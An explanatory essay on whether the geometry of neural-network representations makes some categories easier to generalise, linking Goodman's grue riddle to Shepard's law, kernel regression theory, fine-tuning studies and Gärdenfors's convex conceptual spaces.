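# Whether the geometry of learned representations makes some categories privileged for generalisation

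## Why some categories carry over to new cases and others do not

A learner generalises when it applies what it learned from past cases to new ones. A child who has seen a few dogs recognises the next one, and a spam filter trained on last year's mail sorts today's. Both extend a category to new cases, which philosophers call projection. A category here is any way of dividing things into members and non-members, whether or not people have a word for it. Some categories project well and others badly, and philosophers have argued about why since the 1940s.

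Artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers, provide new material for an older argument about why some categories carry over to new cases and others do not. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which fixes a point in a space of many dimensions. Researchers can measure how far apart the points are, in which directions they vary, and what shapes their clusters have. This layout may determine which categories carry over.

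### Green and grue

A piece of copper that conducts electricity lends some support to the claim that all copper conducts. A man in this room who is a third son lends none to the claim that all men in this room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so form cannot explain why one is good and the other worthless. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty with an invented word. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* gives, one picks a future moment t and defines:

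- x is *grue* if someone examines x before t and x is green, or no one examines x before t and x is blue.
- x is *bleen* if someone examines x before t and x is blue, or no one examines x before t and x is green.

Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been grue, since t is still to come. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses conflict over the first emerald examined after t, because a grue emerald examined then is blue. Anyone can make up any number of such words, each with its own prediction.

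Goodman's definition does not require grue things to change colour at t, though retellings often say they do. The web page *Goodman's original definition of grue* collects the wording from the successive editions of Goodman's book, and includes a later remark in which Goodman denied that a thing must turn from green to blue to stay grue. If all emeralds are grue, those first examined before t are green and those first examined later are blue. This minor philosophical point is useful in machine learning, where "examined before t" corresponds to "in the training set".

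Whether a category is disjunctive depends on the vocabulary used to define it, so inspecting the category alone cannot settle the question. Someone who starts with "green" and "blue" may object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time and joins two colours with an "or", while "green" does neither. But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" in the same way: x is green if someone examines x before t and x is grue, or no one examines x before t and x is bleen. For example, a green emerald that no one examines before t is bleen, so the second half of this definition correctly counts it as green. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so this speaker could make the same objection to "green".

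One can resist the symmetry by looking outside language. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) grants that any theory looks simple in some made-up vocabulary, but argues that two formulations are equivalent only if they also agree on what an observer can measure directly, and how precisely. Equivalence then depends on the observer as well as the wording. Scorzato concedes that seventy years of attempts have produced no widely accepted solution.

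### Habit and evolution

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have projected "green", and other words for the same things, many times but have hardly ever projected "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible if it has supporting instances, no known counterexamples and some cases still to check, and if it is not overridden but every hypothesis that conflicts with it is.

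Goodman's appeal to entrenchment plausibly describes what people do, but it does not explain why relying on entrenched categories should succeed. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that, for all Goodman could show, entrenchment may reflect an accident of history. Entrenchment is also of little use to a learner without a history, such as a network that begins with random settings.

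Later writers call a category projectible when its observed instances support correct conclusions about unobserved ones, regardless of anyone's habits. *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (Valero, 2023) describes projectible categories as those that support many inductive generalisations. Knowing that an animal is a tiger allows one to predict its diet, its hunting and its top speed, whereas knowing that someone discovered it on a Tuesday allows one to predict almost nothing. Projectibility is a matter of degree, since even "things heavier than my head" permits a few predictions, though they may be useless.

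W. V. Quine tried to explain why people's habits of generalising tend to succeed. On Buckner's account of Quine's 1969 essay, evolution shaped human perception so that we readily notice some similarities. Green things look alike to us because spotting them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, while spotting grue things would not have. People are therefore born with a sense of similarity that guides them towards natural kinds (chemical elements are the standard example), which are groupings that exist independently of human purposes.

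Quine's story about our ancestors is a better answer than entrenchment because it offers a reason to trust the starting point. But that reason is practical, and it leaves open whether categories that look unnatural to us might project just as well. Buckner raises this possibility using 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial images, which are pictures altered in ways that can mislead a network without misleading a person. Networks trained only on such images classified ordinary new photographs well, so they had evidently learned predictive features that people cannot see. Quine's story doesn't explain which similarities will be salient to a machine, or whether those similarities are reliable.

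### The riddle for a learning machine

Goodman's puzzle has an exact counterpart in arithmetic. Suppose a learner has the correct yes/no labels for its training examples and must label n new items. Each new item can be in the category or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ ways to extend the category, all consistent with the training labels. Three new items allow 8 extensions and twenty allow 1,048,576. Any given new item is in the category under exactly half of these extensions, so the training data alone give no reason to include it or leave it out. The learner needs some other basis for choosing an extension, which researchers call an inductive bias.

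Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the count for any number of possible labels and illustrate it with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. The rule "each number goes to itself" sends 0 to 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), an algebraic version of grue, fits equally well because the product is zero at all three observed points, but it sends 0 to 9. In total, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations. Restricting the learner to a small family of candidate rules is the standard way to prevent overfitting, but it does not help here because each of the two rules belongs to a family of exactly 361 members.

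*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) recounts David Wolpert's 1996 theorem that every learner scores exactly 50% on unseen items when averaged over all possible yes/no problems. This average treats every labelling as equally likely, but in real problems some labellings are much more likely than others. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that learning must fail. Where the true labellings have short descriptions, a learner that prefers short descriptions can do well. But the length of a description depends on the language used. "Green", for example, has a short description in English but a long one in a language that uses "grue" as a basic term. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language.

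The count also shows that Quine's answer needs a starting point that favours some functions over others before selection begins. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each wired to compute one function on the same nineteen numbers. Each day the creatures are tested on a different number, and only those that answer correctly survive. If the first generation contained all functions in equal proportion, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can strengthen a bias and pass it on, but it cannot create the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that in nature the first bias came from chemistry, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

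### What a network adds

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the starting weights and the wiring are themselves inductive biases. The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input is that layer's *representation* of the input (many papers call it an embedding).

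*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates grue for a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. In every training picture, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network is then tested on a picture in which that pixel is yellow. The training data don't rule out the network now calling cats dogs and dogs cats, because "dog" and "dog if the top-left pixel is red, cat if it is yellow" fit the training pictures equally well. Testing on pictures with a yellow pixel is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) testing, which means the test cases differ in kind from the training cases, here in the colour of one pixel.

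To see what the representation contributes, suppose that the last layer computes only two numbers, a and b. (Real layers compute hundreds or thousands, and a single number may not mean anything on its own.) a is −1 for a cat and +1 for a dog, and b is 0 for a red corner and 1 for a yellow one. The training images all have red corners, so the cats are at (−1, 0) and the dogs at (1, 0). A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of such numbers. This one computes a + w·b, where w is the weight on corner colour, and answers "dog" when the total is positive.

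Any value of w fits the training pictures, since b is always 0 there. Ordinary training changes w in proportion to b, so w keeps its starting value. If it starts at 0, the probe classifies yellow-cornered pictures correctly. If it starts at 3, a yellow-cornered cat scores −1 + 3 = 2, and the probe classifies every yellow-cornered picture as a dog.

A linear probe cannot learn the grue-like category, "dog with a red corner or cat with a yellow one", from this representation. Its members sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle, and its non-members sit at the other two corners, so no straight line separates the two groups. Suppose we replace a with a number c that is +1 for pictures in the grue-like category and −1 for the rest. This changes only the positions of the points. The pair (c, b) carries the same information as (a, b), because c and b together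 determine a. But a linear probe can now read the grue-like category directly from c, and it can no longer learn "dog".

*Fine-tuning* trains an already trained network further on a smaller, specific set of examples, such as two hundred labelled photographs of cats and dogs after millions of assorted ones. It usually adjusts the network's layers, so it can move the points in the representation, whereas a probe leaves them where they are.

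Aaronson and colleagues propose choosing among rival hypotheses by preferring those that depend on few features. In their model, "green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" depends on the kind and the date. They prove that such sparse hypotheses carry over to new data if the features used by the true rule and the learned rule have the same distribution in the training and test data, even if the data differ in every other way. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of available features. A second version of the theorem replaces single features with a few directions in the space, so rotating the axes makes no difference. However, replacing (a, b) with (c, b) is not a rotation, and it reverses which category is sparse. They acknowledge that their account assumes the world is already divided into features, but for a network that division is part of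 what needs explaining.

### Distance as the answer

The idea that geometry could supply the missing preference for some categories over others comes from psychology. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation, under which the tendency to extend a property from one item to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them in a psychological space. Psychologists construct this space from people's responses, placing items that people treat as similar close together.

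Shepard gave a reason for the shape of the curve. Suppose a learner finds that a berry of a certain darkness is edible. Edible berries presumably fill some stretch of the darkness scale, but the learner doesn't know where it begins or how long it is. If the stretch is s units long and contains the first berry, the probability that it also contains a berry d units away is 1 − d/s, or zero when d is larger than s. For example, a stretch of 10 units contains a berry 4 units away with probability 0.6. The learner then averages this probability over all possible values of s. If the probability of length s is proportional to s·e⁻ˢ, the average is exactly e⁻ᵈ, and other assumptions give curves of similar shape.

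Early tests of the universal law of generalisation used simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, collected 605,019 human judgments of similarity and generalisation for natural images and found that the law held there too. The law looks secure as a regularity in human behaviour, but this doesn't establish that nearness is a good guide to the world. Chater and Vitányi, in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, derive the law from an abstract measure of distance, and treat why items that lie close together tend to share properties as "a different and much harder question".

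In the cat and dog example, the representation (a, b) places a yellow-cornered cat 1 unit from the training cats and about 2.24 units from the training dogs. If generalisation has strength e⁻ᵈ, where d is distance, the strength is 0.37 for "cat" and 0.11 for "dog", so the picture gets the right label. In (c, b) the two distances are swapped, so the same picture gets the label "dog". Shepard's law holds in both spaces, but it gives the right category only if the space was right to begin with. The same is true of refinements such as the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural categories fill convex regions.

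So the geometric answer to Goodman contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence for another:

1. Some categories generalise more easily. A given learner, using a given representation, extends them to new cases from fewer examples, or more reliably, than rival categories that fit the same examples. Such categories are *privileged* for that learner.
2. Geometry is the cause. If someone rearranged the points and left everything else alone, different categories would become privileged.
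3. The privileged categories are the right ones. They are projectible: what the learner concludes about new cases by means of them is true.

An experimenter can establish the first claim by counting errors, without looking inside the network. A match between the layout of the points and the pattern of errors is not enough to establish the second, because the training data may have produced both, and in the probe above the starting value of w also affected the result. The third can be false even when the other two are true. Freiesleben cites a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. For that classifier, "picture with snow" may well have been the easier category to learn, and geometry may well have been the reason, but relying on snow would lead it to misclassify a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

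## What it means for a representation to privilege a category

A category is privileged only relative to a representation and a learner. Changing either can reverse which of two categories is easier to learn.

### Moving the points and changing the learner

Nothing about a category alone makes it easy or hard to learn, because adding one number to the representation of every item can make any category easy. Let the number be M for members and −M for everything else. If no two of the original points are more than R apart, two items on the same side are still at most R apart, but a member and a non-member are now at least 2M apart. Suppose the learner gives each new item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Once 2M exceeds R, one labelled example from each side is enough to classify all the other items correctly. This works for "dog", for grue, and for a category chosen by tossing coins.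 It is useless as a method, because computing the extra number for a new item requires already knowing whether the item is a member.

Stretching an axis is a milder change that can have the same effect. In the cat and dog example, where a represents the animal and b the corner colour, suppose the learner has two labelled pictures, a red-cornered cat at (−1, 0) and a yellow-cornered dog at (1, 1). The labels could refer to the animal or to the corner colour. A yellow-cornered cat at (−1, 1) is 1 unit from the training cat and 2 units from the training dog, so the nearest-neighbour learner gives it the cat's label. Multiplying b by 3 increases the distance to the training cat to 3 units but leaves the distance to the training dog at 2. The learner then gives the picture the dog's label, so it is now sorting by corner colour instead of by animal.

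A linear probe with a penalty on large weights behaves in the same way. Suppose it must output −1 for the training cat and +1 for the training dog, using the smallest possible weights and any constant term. It gives the yellow-cornered cat −0.6 before the stretch and about +0.38 after it. Stretching does not change which categories a probe can separate, since a weight of w/3 on 3b has the same effect as a weight of w on b. It changes only how large the weights have to be. Corner colour now needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so a learner with a penalty on large weights uses it more.

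Stretching an axis does not affect some other learners. A decision tree sorts items by comparing one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so it sorts them the same way however long the axis is. Rotating the whole space preserves every distance and the size of every set of weights, so the nearest-neighbour learner and the penalised probe generalise exactly as before. But a property that used to sit on one coordinate is now spread over several, and the tree may need many splits to recover it. Whether a representation favours "dog" therefore depends on the learner.

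### Privileged directions and privileged bases

Researchers who study the internals of language models also use the term *privileged basis*, which is a different idea. A direction is a line through representation space along which a property varies, and it can run at any angle to the axes. A basis is the set of axes, and each axis corresponds to one number the network computes, often the output of a single unit or "neuron". The basis is privileged if its axes behave differently from random directions.

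Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. In principle, one could rotate this stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it without changing what the network computes, so its axes should be arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why in practice they are not. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so treats the axes as special. The fuller abstract on Anthropic's website also confidently rules out two other explanations, layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers in the stream) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

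*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up experiment, supports the diagnosis. Its model had 12 million parameters, compared with 200 million in the original work, and was trained on simple stories. The privileged basis disappeared with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no separate adjustment for each weight.

A privileged basis does not by itself privilege any category for a learner that relies on distances. A property that lies along one neuron has no advantage over a property of equal size that lies at an angle to all of them, but a larger property does have an advantage. The small model in the follow-up also developed outlier channels, which are coordinates with unusually large values, and such a coordinate can dominate distances just as the stretched corner-colour axis did. A direction's influence on this learner depends on how far the points spread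 along it, and there is a theory that makes this exact.

### Kernel regression

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) gives a formula for how many examples a learner needs for a given category. The learner uses a *kernel*, a function K(x, x′) that assigns each pair of inputs a similarity score. The simplest kernel multiplies two representations coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Another, the Gaussian kernel, decays exponentially with the squared distance between them, much like Shepard's curve.

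Kernel regression predicts the label of a new item as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training items. The weights minimise the squared error on the training items plus a penalty for complicated functions. A number λ, the *ridge*, sets the strength of the penalty. For a category, the labels can be +1 for members and −1 for non-members.

What counts as complicated depends on the kernel, and one can find out by breaking the kernel into *eigenfunctions*, or modes. Each mode φ is a pattern of values over the inputs. Take all the inputs x′, weight the pattern's value at each by its similarity to x, and average. For most patterns the result is a different pattern, but a mode comes back unchanged except for a constant factor η, its *eigenvalue*:

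average over x′ of K(x, x′)·φ(x′) = η·φ(x)

The product of two different modes averages to zero, and combinations of modes can produce any function that the kernel can express. With the simplest kernel, the modes are the main directions of variation in the representation, and each mode's eigenvalue is the mean squared coordinate of the points along its direction. If the four kinds of cat and dog picture are equally common, a has eigenvalue 1 and b has eigenvalue 0.5. Tripling b raises its eigenvalue to 4.5, so the corner then has a larger eigenvalue than the animal. The mean also depends on how common each input is, so privilege in this theory depends on the data as well as on the representation and the learner.

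Now suppose that the true category contains various modes in various amounts. The *power* p on a mode is the square of its amount. With P training examples and random label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on new items from the same distribution is:

E = [σ²γ + Σ p·(κ/(κ + Pη))²] / (1 − γ)

κ = λ + Σ κη/(κ + Pη)

γ = Σ Pη²/(κ + Pη)²

Each sum runs over all the modes. κ appears on both sides of its own equation, so the equation has to be solved for it. κ acts as a threshold, in that the learner has mostly learned the modes for which Pη is well above κ and has learned little of those for which Pη is well below it. On average over possible training sets, the learner recovers a share Pη/(Pη + κ) of each mode. The formula squares the missing share, κ/(Pη + κ), weights it by the power on that mode and adds up the results. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the randomness in which training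 examples are drawn.

Without noise, modes with larger eigenvalues always have smaller proportional errors, whatever the number of examples P. This is called *spectral bias*. To apply it to a whole category, Canatar and colleagues number the modes from the largest eigenvalue down and define the cumulative power C(ρ) as the fraction of the category's power in the first ρ modes. They prove that if two categories over the same inputs have different C curves, and one curve is never below the other, the category with the higher curve has the lower error relative to its total power at every P. They call this fit between category and kernel *task-model alignment*. It gives the most exact available meaning to the claim that a representation privileges one category over another.

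### A worked example

Suppose a kernel has three modes, with eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.001, and is fitted to ten noise-free examples with a ridge of about 0.084. Then κ is 0.1. Substituting this value into the equation gives three terms of about 0.0099, 0.0050 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.1 with the ridge. Suppose also that a green-like category lies entirely on the first mode and a grue-like one entirely on the third.

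| Mode | Eigenvalue | Share learned from ten examples | Error left, relative to no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (green-like) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Third (grue-like) | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

After ten examples, a learner has almost fully learned the green-like category but very little of the grue-like one. Learning even half of the third mode would take about 87 examples. Rescaling the representation to swap the first and third eigenvalues would reverse which category is easier to learn.

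Which of two categories is easier to learn can depend on how many examples the learner gets. For instance, the C curves cross for a category that lies wholly on the second mode and one that splits its power equally between the first and third. The split category has the lower error after one example, because the learner has already picked up much of the first mode, but the higher error after ten, because the learner has still picked up almost none of the third.

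This example covers only part of Goodman's problem, in which two categories agree on every example seen so far. The table gives the error when the labels come from the category in question. If two categories with labels of +1 and −1 lie on different modes, they disagree on half of all inputs, and the chance that ten random examples fail to distinguish them is 1 in 1,024.

The penalty breaks that kind of tie. A function with power p on a mode of eigenvalue η incurs a penalty proportional to p/η, so the green-like category has a penalty of 1 and the grue-like one a penalty of 1,000. Suppose the two agree on every training example, and ignore the second mode and the ridge. The function that fits the data with the smallest penalty then mixes the two in proportion to their eigenvalues, about 99.9% green-like and 0.1% grue-like. Where the two disagree about a new item, the prediction therefore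 follows the green-like category. The eigenvalues play the role that Goodman gave to entrenchment, and as with entrenchment, it remains to be explained why this kernel, rather than one with the eigenvalues swapped, should suit the world.

A more general result of Canatar and colleagues partly explains why categories like grue tend to take many examples to learn. It applies to kernels that depend only on distances or angles, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions. The modes then fall into groups by degree. Weighted sums of coordinates have degree 1, products of two coordinates have degree 2, and so on. The learner needs roughly Dᵏ examples to learn the modes of degree k. In 100 dimensions, that means roughly a hundred examples for a weighted sum and ten thousand for a product. "Dog with a red corner or cat with a yellow one" is a product of animal and corner colour, each written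 as +1 or −1, so a learner of this kind would need many more examples to learn it than to learn "dog".

But this depends on the animal being a coordinate. If the coordinate c from the previous section replaces it, "dog" becomes the product and the grue-like category becomes the simple one. The simplest kernel is the extreme case, because it cannot express products at all, so they have eigenvalue zero. Canatar and colleagues show that the parts of a category on modes with eigenvalue zero act like random noise in the labels, however many examples the learner sees.

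### Zeros, ones, eights and nines

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They compared two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. They used the *neural tangent kernel* of a two-layer network, in which two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the network's weights would push the network's output in the same direction on both.

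The error fell faster for 0 against 1 than for 8 against 9, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. The eigenvalues were very similar in the two tasks, so they could not explain the difference. But C(ρ) rose faster for 0 against 1, which means that more of that distinction lay along the leading modes of the kernel. A plot of the images along the top two modes showed the 0s and 1s well separated and the 8s and 9s much less so. In a test with the Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the eigenvalues were again similar and the cumulative power very different.

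The digit result warrants caution for two reasons. First, the theorem about C(ρ) compares categories over the same inputs, whereas images of 0s and 1s are different inputs from images of 8s and 9s, so Canatar and colleagues offer the explanation only as a heuristic. Second, computing C(ρ) this way requires the labels of the whole dataset, including the test items, so it can explain afterwards why one distinction was easier than another but can't be used to predict this for an unlabelled task.

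Still, the evidence for the second of the three claims, that geometry is the cause, is unusually good for kernel regression, because the kernel and the ridge completely determine what the learner does with a given set of examples. Changing the kernel changes the generalisation, and the formula gives by how much. This may not hold for a network that is not doing kernel regression.

### When the test cases differ from the training cases

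The formula above assumes that new items come from the same distribution as the training examples. Goodman's emeralds and the photographs with yellow corners break this assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extends the theory to such cases.

A shift in the test distribution changes how much each of the learner's mistakes counts, but not what it has learned. Canatar and colleagues' extension tracks this with an *overlap matrix*, a square table whose entry for each pair of modes is the average of their product over the test distribution. If the training and test distributions match, the table has ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the worked example, the learner is missing 91% of the grue-like category on the third mode. If the values of that mode are typically twice as large among the test items as among the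 training items, the diagonal entry is 4, and the error from the missing part counts four times as much. If the third mode is close to zero on the test items, the same gap adds almost nothing to the test error.

So a shift can make the error smaller as well as larger. To show this, the group took 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s and used the formula to search for the weightings of the test images that would most help or most hurt. A real network with three layers of 2,000 units then did better on the helpful weighting and worse on the harmful one, as predicted. They also fixed the test distribution and searched for the best training images. With 30 training examples, the best images were mostly near the centre of their class. But weightings chosen for one training set size could do worse than ordinary sampling at a larger size.

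The case closest to grue is a direction that does not vary in training. Canatar and colleagues analyse this case for linear regression with 120 coordinates. The true rule depends on 60 of them, but mostly on 40. If the training data vary along only 30 or 40 coordinates, the part of the rule that depends on the others stays unlearned, and the error never reaches zero, however many examples there are. With fewer than 60 examples, though, training on the 40 most important coordinates gives a lower error than training on all 60, because the learner has less to work out and does not use up examples on coordinates that hardly matter.

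In the original set of red-cornered training pictures, corner colour is one such missing direction. The penalised learner puts no weight on it, and so in effect treats it as irrelevant. As before, whether this produces "dog" or the grue-like category depends on whether the representation contains *a* or *c*, and more red-cornered pictures would not help. The theory thus states the riddle precisely in terms of kernels, but a good kernel is still needed.

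The group acknowledges that the theory also has practical limits. Choosing the best training distribution requires knowing the test distribution exactly. The derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though its predictions fit the experiments well. For neural networks, the theory holds only while the network behaves like a fixed kernel.

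### When the representation changes during learning

The last limit matters most, because a linear probe on a frozen layer has a fixed kernel, but a network that trains all its layers moves the points as it learns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what theorists know about the difference. In the *lazy* regime, the weights and hidden representations hardly change, but many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, and the neural tangent kernel stays constant. In the *rich* regime, the representations adapt to the task. The same network can train in either regime, since scaling its output up pushes training towards the lazy regime and scaling it down pushes it towards the rich one.

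Theories of the lazy regime often overestimate how many examples a network needs because they leave out its ability to learn new features. A category that aligns with the trailing modes before training might therefore still be easy to learn, if training aligns it with the leading modes. For a network in the rich regime, the C(ρ) of its initial kernel describes only the alignment before training.

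The theory may suit fine-tuning better, because fine-tuning starts from weights that are already good and often uses little data, so the weights may not have to move far. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets out two conditions for kernel behaviour. Each step must change the output by about as much as the *gradient* (the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight) predicts, and the gradient for each input must stay about the same as it was before fine-tuning. Across 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often met these conditions when the task was to fill in a blank, such as completing "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible" after a film review. Without a meaningful prompt, the kernel predicted labels poorly.

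More recent work supports the first condition for much larger models, at least for modest changes. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026), the gradient was used to predict how single updates to one layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, changed its output on 100 factual statements. The predictions were accurate for small and moderate updates but not for very large ones. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors within 2% for a similar approximation in several settings, and also reports further checks on language models with up to 34 billion parameters. However, that error is relative to the whole output, so it could be a considerable part of the change if fine-tuning changes the output only slightly.

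There is also evidence that the weights stay close to their starting values. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and found an average drift below 0.011 in every group of weights. They also divided the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues by the largest one, which gives a rough count of the modes that carry any real signal. When they trained through a single position in the text, this count was between 1.5 and 5.2 in all three models they tested. If the kernel picture holds, a few directions get most of the benefit of the examples, and a category that lies elsewhere will be slow to learn. Kowsher and Chen treat the theory as a guide to designing training methods and do not claim that it describes fine-tuning exactly. The theory requires a stable kernel, which a small average drift suggests but does not establish.

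Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove that penalising movement away from the original weights limits how far fine-tuning can stray from its linear approximation. They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. On a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation was 2.79 with no penalty, 3.40 with a weak penalty and 1.71 with the strongest. Accuracy peaked at 93.0% with a moderate penalty and dropped to 89.3% with the strongest.

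Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict fine-tuning results in advance. From 32 training examples, they computed the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, adding a small constant to both. When they fine-tuned the same layers on four datasets, a higher ratio mostly went with lower accuracy, but this pattern didn't hold across different choices of layers. This is weaker support for task-model alignment than it may appear, because the ratio doesn't use the labels. It measures how uneven the modes are, so two categories over the same inputs would get the same ratio even if one lay on the first mode and the other on the last.

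*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during the fine-tuning of pretrained transformers if they are wide enough. But stability also depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) points out that the kernel does not stay constant under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a network to sort items into classes. A penalty on the weights restores the lazy regime. Without that penalty, the theory is weakest for the kind of training that teaches categories.

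These results make a fixed kernel a reasonable first approximation for light fine-tuning but a risky one for anything heavier, because fine-tuning can sometimes reshape a model's representations substantially. A fuller theory has to let the kernel change. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) presents such a theory for very wide networks trained first on a source task and then on a target task. Its simplest version uses linear networks and assumes unlimited data for the source task. In that version, pretraining in the rich regime stretches the kernel along the direction that the source task depends on, much as the experimenter did by hand in the example of the stretched axis, and leaves the other directions unchanged. The amount of stretching, χ, grows with the strength of feature learning.

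How much this helps with the target task depends on how well the two tasks align. Suppose there are half as many target examples as dimensions, and χ is 2. Without pretraining, the error is 0.5. If the target task depends on exactly the same direction as the source task, the formula gives an error of 0.125. If the alignment between the two directions is 0.5, the error is 0.41, and if they are at right angles, it is still 0.5, so pretraining doesn't help. With limited source data, pretraining can do harm, because the network stretches a direction that partly reflects chance patterns in the sample. Lauditi and colleagues find that it is then often better to let the representation change again while the network learns the target task.

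## Categories as convex regions

Kernel theory ranks categories by how many examples a learner needs. In an older proposal, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors instead considers the shape of a category's region in the space. A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In symbols, if x and y are in the region, then so is tx + (1 − t)y for every t from 0 to 1. A disc is convex, but a doughnut or a pair of separate discs is not, because a line across the hole or the gap leaves the region.

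Gärdenfors proposes that a natural property is a convex region of a *conceptual space*, which, like Shepard's psychological space, places similar objects close together. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, he divides such a space into domains, such as colour, shape and force, each with its own geometry. The colour domain has three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and researchers can construct it from people's judgments of similarity. "Green" is a region of this one domain, whereas a concept like "dog" includes regions of several domains and information about how they are correlated. Convexity is necessary for naturalness but not sufficient, so a convex region can still be a useless category.

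### The case for convexity

One argument for the convexity criterion supposes that a person has a prototype, or typical example, for each category and assigns every new item to the nearest one. The squared distance from an item x to a prototype p is |x|² − 2x·p + |p|². The squared distance to another prototype q also includes |x|², which cancels when the two are compared, leaving a weighted sum of x's coordinates plus a constant. The boundary between the two categories is therefore flat, and each side is convex, meaning that if two items lie on one side, so does everything between them. With more prototypes, each category is the overlap of several such sides, which is also convex.

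Convexity would explain how people learn a category from few examples. Someone who has seen three members of a category and knows it is convex can include every point in the triangle between them, whereas they would have no reason to include any of those points if they knew nothing about the category's shape. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, call this ease of learning a main argument for convexity.

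Interpolation of this kind supports conclusions only about category membership. Conclusions about other properties need a further premise. *From Actions to Effects* (Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien, 2018) supplies one, using the example "Victoria hit Oscar". A listener assumes a typical hit, near the centre of the region of forces that count as hitting, and knows from experience that such a force causes pain. If pain varies continuously with force, and the typical case lies well inside the region of pain, then a slightly different hit will also hurt.

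Combining convex categories with "and" also produces a convex category, because the overlap of two convex regions is convex. Combining them with "or" can produce one that isn't convex. For example, "small" and "large" each fill an unbroken stretch of the size scale, but "small or large" has a gap in the middle. This is a geometric version of the complaint that grue is two categories joined by an "or".

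The best evidence comes from colour. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, cite a 2010 analysis that supported the view that colour words pick out convex regions. The analysis used the World Color Survey, a large dataset of colour words in many languages. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also tested whether convex colour categories are easier to learn. They generated many artificial colour vocabularies, each dividing the same colour space into seven categories. They scored each category's convexity by dividing its size by the size of its *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains it, so a category that fills 60% of its hull scores 0.6.

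Neural networks trained on each vocabulary for a fixed time, then classified colours they had not seen. They were more accurate with more convex vocabularies, even after a statistical control for whether flat boundaries could separate the categories. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also cite experiments in which human adults and baboons learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones.

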